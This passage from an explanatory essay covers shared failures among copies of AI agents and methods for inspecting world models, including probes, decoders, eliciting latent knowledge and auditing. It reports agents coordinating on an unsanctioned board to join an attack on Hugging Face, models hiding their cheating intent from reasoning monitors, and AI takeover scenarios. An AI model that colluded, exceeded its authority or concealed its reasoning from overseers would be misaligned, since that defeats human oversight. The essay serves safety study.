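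*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argued that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary. But replies to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

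Schaeffer and colleagues also found more variety than the original description of two main clusters suggested, though 90% of the original replies about time mentioned a river. Asking for a less predictable answer increased the measured variety, so prompting may partly fix the problem without retraining.

The Hivemind study didn't measure how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. But Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers on creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Together, these results suggest that models are likely to be more similar to one another than people are, though how much more is uncertain.

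This evidence comes from hiring tools and language models, not world-model agents. Robots that learn in different buildings might share fewer errors than models trained on mostly the same text. But the ring attack on KataGo also worked against other leading Go programs, so learned agents that plan can share weaknesses too.

### About 700 of 1,200 agents

Copies with the same weights don't always act alike, because each has its own task and history. For example, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

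The agents didn't all behave alike. Most of the agents launched never used the board, and at least one that learned of the attack judged it malicious and refused to join. But they weren't independent either. They read one another's messages and divided up the work, and hundreds of them joined a project that nobody had assigned.

The ratio of 700 to 1,200 doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced one another, because about 700 would also be expected to join if each had an independent 58% chance of joining. The other 500 didn't necessarily refuse. Some may have stopped running by the afternoon of July 11, when METR found that the vast majority of agents using the board were taking part. The main lesson for designers is that tests of a single copy can't show what many copies will do once they can communicate.

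### One correction or many competitors

A major advantage of having many copies is that engineers can correct all of them at once. If a robot in one hospital frightens patients by passing behind them, its manufacturer can fix the cost function and update every robot that night. With ten different designs, ten teams would have to find and fix their own versions of the problem. However, a bad update can spread the same way, and being able to update every copy helps only if people notice the error while they can still correct it.

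In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) considers an extreme case in which one AI system gains control of everything. Its developers would have to get its values right on the first try. With many systems of similar power, people could apply what they learned from the first failure to the next system. Well-behaved systems could also contain a dangerous one if defense is at least as easy as attack. Millidge thinks a world with many systems is somewhat more likely, because returns from AI self-improvement seem to diminish and rivals can form coalitions against a leader.

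But competition can also erode values. Suppose one kind of AI system reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on helping people and grows by 9%. If they start with equal resources, the helpful kind will have only 29% of the total after a century. Its own resources will still have grown more than 5,000-fold, so the smaller share alone wouldn't stop it from helping people. The greater danger is that the other kind uses its advantage to take over, or that the helpful systems stop helping in order to keep up.

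*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which human kindness and fairness also evolved under competition because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Millidge expects AI systems to develop similar values only under conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. Systems that can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them might not need general rules against it.

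A million copies of one agent do not fit neatly into either of Millidge's two cases. They might not provide the checks he expects from many systems, because copies that share a flaw in their values may not see anything wrong with one another's behavior.

### Architecture or market

None of the monolithic proposals requires everyone to use the same agent. Ten companies could build LeCun's architecture with different training data and cost functions, and a single company could give each customer different weights. A composite design such as a patchwork AGI would also be a monoculture if most of its agents were copies of one base model.

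Market concentration determines how many exact copies there are, but it doesn't fully explain why models share errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, a shared company added only about 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. When two models there were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often on questions both got wrong. Breaking up a dominant supplier would therefore help with faulty updates and badly chosen values, but it might do little about mistakes that all the best models make.

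The architecture matters mainly because it makes diversity harder to add later. A hospital with a composite system could buy another company's route planner, but a hospital with a monolithic agent would have to replace the whole agent. A mistake in the agent's single cost function also affects everything it does, from delivering parcels to moving patients.

If every agent kept learning from its own experience, as in Sutton's version, the copies would gradually become different and fewer of them would fail together. But a correction designed for the original might no longer work on all of them, so engineers would lose much of the advantage of fixing an error once.

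## Inspecting what the system knows and plans

Engineers would have to inspect an agent's internals as well as its behavior to find a mistake before it spreads to every copy. Supporters of explicit planning expect this to be fairly easy, because the planner produces candidate plans, predicted states and scores before the agent acts, and a computer can record them all. Skeptics think it will be hard because the predicted states are lists of learned numbers whose meanings nobody chose.

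### What a planner's log contains

Both expectations are partly right. The hospital robot's log could show that it compared three routes with costs of 7, 5 and 9. If its designers wrote separate cost terms, the log could also show how much travel and discomfort each added to the total. A policy that reacts immediately leaves no comparable record. But the critic adds only a single number to each total, without an explanation, and someone must translate the predicted states before the log can show whether the robot predicted meeting a patient.

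How much people can read without that translation depends on the design.

| Design | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Images decoded from predicted states | What the critic responds to in those states |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards and values, and how often the search tried each move | What the predicted states contain |
| LeCun's JEPA agent | The cost of each plan, term by term | What the predicted states contain, since there is no decoder |
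| Language-model agent | Written reasoning and forecasts | Whether the text matches the computation behind the action |

Dreamer's images let an engineer watch the future the policy practiced in, but a single image doesn't show speed. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, another agent that learns from reward, on three simple control tasks. They could usually recover positions from the latent states with errors of 0% to 7%, relative to a control with shuffled data. Velocity errors were 3% to 22%, and were much larger in models trained on images than in models given the exact physical state.

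The researchers also compared each model's rollouts with the latent states it computed from what really happened. In a task where the agent has to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, TD-MPC2 trained on images scored about 30% after ten steps, where 100% is perfect agreement. Agents trained on reward could still solve their tasks with very inaccurate rollouts, perhaps because their policy and value networks made up for the model's errors. An engineer who reads such a rollout learns what the model predicted, but this may not explain why the agent succeeded.

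MuZero is harder to interpret because its latent state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the latent space groups states with similar values. This helps a planner, but an engineer can learn little from it beyond whether a state is good or bad. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* added a decoder during training and used it to draw the imagined positions. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the drawings were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20 moves. They were also blurry for impossible positions, such as one with two stones on the same point, so engineers might be able to use blur to detect when the search has reached positions unlike those in its training.

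In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded screen. The latent state may not have contained it, or the decoder may have left it out because it covers so few pixels. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played, which suggests that designers could make such agents more readable without making them play much worse. However, the decoder's errors also shaped the latent states, so the decoded screens don't show what an ordinary MuZero network contains.

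MuZero's search averages the values of many imagined positions, so even a perfect drawing of one imagined game wouldn't explain why MuZero chose its move. In Go, these averages were much more accurate than the values of single positions deep in a rollout, because some errors canceled out.

JEPAs are hard to inspect by design, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, but engineers can train a decoder afterward while keeping the JEPA frozen. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) did this with LeWorldModel and obtained increasingly accurate pictures of simple scenes. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) trained decoders on the latent states that a navigation model predicted 0.4 seconds ahead. These decoders recovered free space, depth and object layout more accurately than decoders trained on features that four standard image encoders extracted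 from the real future image.

These results are encouraging for short forecasts, but a decoder can also add details that are missing from the latent state. If every corridor in its training images has a handrail, it may draw one in any corridor.

### Reading one fact with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that engineers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, such as whether a door is open. They record the activations x in thousands of situations where they know the answer. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

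score for k = wₖ · x

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights wₖ, and the engineers then test the probe on new situations. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of this formula. It can read more complicated encodings, but it may also work out the answer itself from raw information that the larger network never processed.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used probes on Othello-GPT, the network that learned from lists of Othello moves. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, with each square written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the data described a board. The network's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did almost as well when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening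 from the training data, so it couldn't have simply memorized the games.

Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The error rate was about 26% on an untrained copy of the network, which served as a baseline because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way.

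*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board well from a network trained on Othello if they look for "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, because the network encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. These labels are more useful for predicting the next move than the fixed colors a human observer would use. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported further evidence that they learn the board.

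AlphaZero is a harder case because it is much stronger than any human player and learned without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed it for human chess concepts ranging from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to king safety and a complete evaluation of the position. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's internal layers than from its input, so the network was making that information easier to read. In a separate analysis, they found that AlphaZero's evaluations early in training depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and that king safety and piece mobility became important later.

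McGrath and colleagues' probes usually recovered the concepts incompletely, so AlphaZero's version of king safety may differ from a grandmaster's. They also stress that their method measures correlation and can't show what caused a move.

### Why a readable fact may not matter

A probe might read the color of the walls from a robot's activations even if color never affects its route. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that probe scores can reveal little about behavior. It compared four working versions of LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task Push-T. Linear probes read the state of the scene about equally well from all four, but the original succeeded 49% of the time and the best version 93%.

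Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact physical state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The planner's reward fell as the noise increased, but probes could still read every state perfectly. The probes showed only the state at each moment, not that the predictions of what would happen next were getting worse.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a fact by changing its activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checking whether the network's behavior changes to match. Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT. For example, they adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as black instead of white, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error.

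| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A position that legal play could reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| A position that legal play could never reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially persuasive because the network can't have learned its answers from games that reached those positions. Together, the results are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves.

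*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied similar methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models of Atari games. Linear probes could read the score and the positions of objects from the models' activations, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions correspondingly. These models are closer to the agents that LeCun and Sutton want, though Breakout and Pong are far simpler than a hospital.

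An edit can also push a network into a state that would never arise naturally, in which case its reaction may mean little. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in tests on a small version of DreamerV3. Besides removing or strengthening a supposed "confusion" signal, the method replaces it with the corresponding part of another real state.

### Plans inside a network without a planner

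The best evidence that researchers can find and change a learned plan comes from an agent with no built-in planner or explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies the kind of Sokoban network that had solved more levels when DeepMind gave it extra time. In the paper's version of Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

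Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that, for each square, the agent might record the direction from which it will next step there and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Linear probes predicted both directions far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

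The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when it had to wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the plans affected the agent's behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random edits of a similar size.

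| Network layer | Agent's own route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the plans guide behavior, although redirecting boxes was less reliable than redirecting the agent. The setting was unusually favorable because the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board and the researchers correctly guessed which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

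The result suggests that engineers may be able to read the plans of a monolithic agent even if it was built only to react. But it also suggests that an explicit planner's log might not record all of the agent's planning, since a network may develop a planner on its own.

### Concepts that people don't have yet

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people might not have. They looked for directions in its activations that separate lines of play its search selects from lines it rejects. They kept the directions that contained something absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose the same moves as AlphaZero.

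Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's defenses. It then brought the bishop back. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis.

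All four players improved, but each attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per test, and the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The study suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered. But the players were among the best in the world and still often failed to find AlphaZero's move, and a hospital would need to understand its robot's reasons more reliably than that.

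### A reader that reports what people would believe

The researchers trained all these probes on cases where they knew the right answer. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center considered cases where people can be fooled. In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the people still see a diamond, even though the system's world model may represent the theft.

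Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the world model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could learn to agree with those labels. One translates what the world model represents, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would say. The hospital robot's reporter could have the same problem:

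| Situation | World model represents | Person watching the camera says | Translator says | Imitator says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm patient in view | Calm | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| An upset patient in view | Upset | Upset | Upset | Upset |
| A patient upset by a robot passing behind them | Upset | Calm | Upset | Calm |

If the training data contains only the first two situations, both reporters get every answer right, so the engineers can't tell from training which one they have. They could add the third situation by asking a nurse to stand in front of the patient and supply the correct label. This works for anything a person can check in some other way, but not for the consequences of a plan that no human expert understands.

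The 2021 report looks for a method that would work even in the worst case, and it describes how each of its proposals could fail. Ordinary training might still produce the translator quite often, but nobody knows how often, and an engineer would need some way to tell whether it had.

Translation is harder still when the system's concepts don't match those in the question. Finding out which of its concepts correspond to human ones is called *ontology identification*. This is easy in Othello once someone notices the mismatch, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. But a robot might have no single feature for "upset", only many features for posture, breathing and sound that combine differently in each patient. The readable world models that Dalrymple and Bengio want would avoid much of this problem, because people would choose or at least understand the models' terms.

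### When the features change under the cost

LeCun's cost module also reads latent states, so it can misread them just as a reporter can. A little algebra also shows why Byrnes worried that features could change their meaning under a fixed cost. Let f be the world model, so that f(z, a) is the state it predicts after action a in state z, and let R be a rotation or reflection of the feature space. A second agent could use the features z′ = Rz and the world model

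f′(z′, a) = R f(R⁻¹z′, a)

Its predictions are exactly as good as the first agent's. But a frozen cost module C, which used to compute C(z), now computes C(Rz).

Suppose a robot's latent state is (6, 1), where the first number tracks a patient's discomfort and the second tracks the distance to the next door. A cost module that reads the first number outputs a cost of 6. If further training swaps the two features, the state becomes (1, 6) and the cost falls to 1, even though the patient's discomfort and the robot's predictive accuracy haven't changed.

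LeWorldModel's loss doesn't prevent this. Rotating the features preserves the distances between them, so the prediction error stays the same. It also preserves the shape of a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in every direction, which is the shape SIGReg checks for. Continued training would probably shift the features gradually rather than swap them outright, which would make the change harder to notice.

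Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider observed a similar effect when they scrambled the coordinates of the pole-balancing task without losing any information. Nonlinear probes could still recover the state perfectly, but linear probes did poorly.

Engineers could run the old and new encoders on the same recordings and refit the cost module so that it gives the same scores as before. This should work for situations like those in the recordings. It doesn't help when the new features capture a distinction the old ones missed, such as the difference between a calm patient and a sedated one, because the old cost module couldn't score the two differently.

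### Reasoning in words

A language-model agent writes its reasoning in ordinary language, which seems to avoid the translation problem. The text can be very informative, but it can also leave out factors that affected the agent's decision. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

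Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave out the intention and often kept cheating. Similarly, a world-model agent trained to satisfy a probe might move the information to where the probe couldn't read it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that reading GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become a less dependable way to catch misbehavior.

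A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues is about verbalizable representations, the internal representations that a model can put into words. Auditors would need another way to read the model's other representations.

### What an audit would have to show

A successful audit of the hospital robot would need evidence on several points:

- **The reader is right when the sensors mislead.** Auditors could stage scenes in which a patient faces away from the robot while a second camera, which the robot can't access, records the patient's face.
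- **The facts it reads affect the plan.** If auditors change "patient in the corridor" to "corridor empty", the robot should become more willing to go that way. Changing the color of the walls should make no difference.
- **It doesn't miss anything important.** Auditors could keep the facts they can read and replace the rest of the latent state with that of another real scene where the same facts hold. If the robot often picks a different route, something they haven't read is influencing it.
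- **The logged plan leads to the action.** The policy can act without the planner, so auditors would have to check habitual actions separately.
- **The results still hold after an update.** If each copy keeps learning on its own, auditors might have to repeat the tests for each one.

Auditors would need to test the reader on about 3,000 independent scenes, without a failure, to be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one scene in 1,000. The result would apply only to scenes like the ones they staged.

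The auditors should also show that they can find a problem when there is one. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. For a world-model agent, one group of engineers could train the critic to underestimate discomfort near windows, then see whether a second group could find the flaw without a hint.
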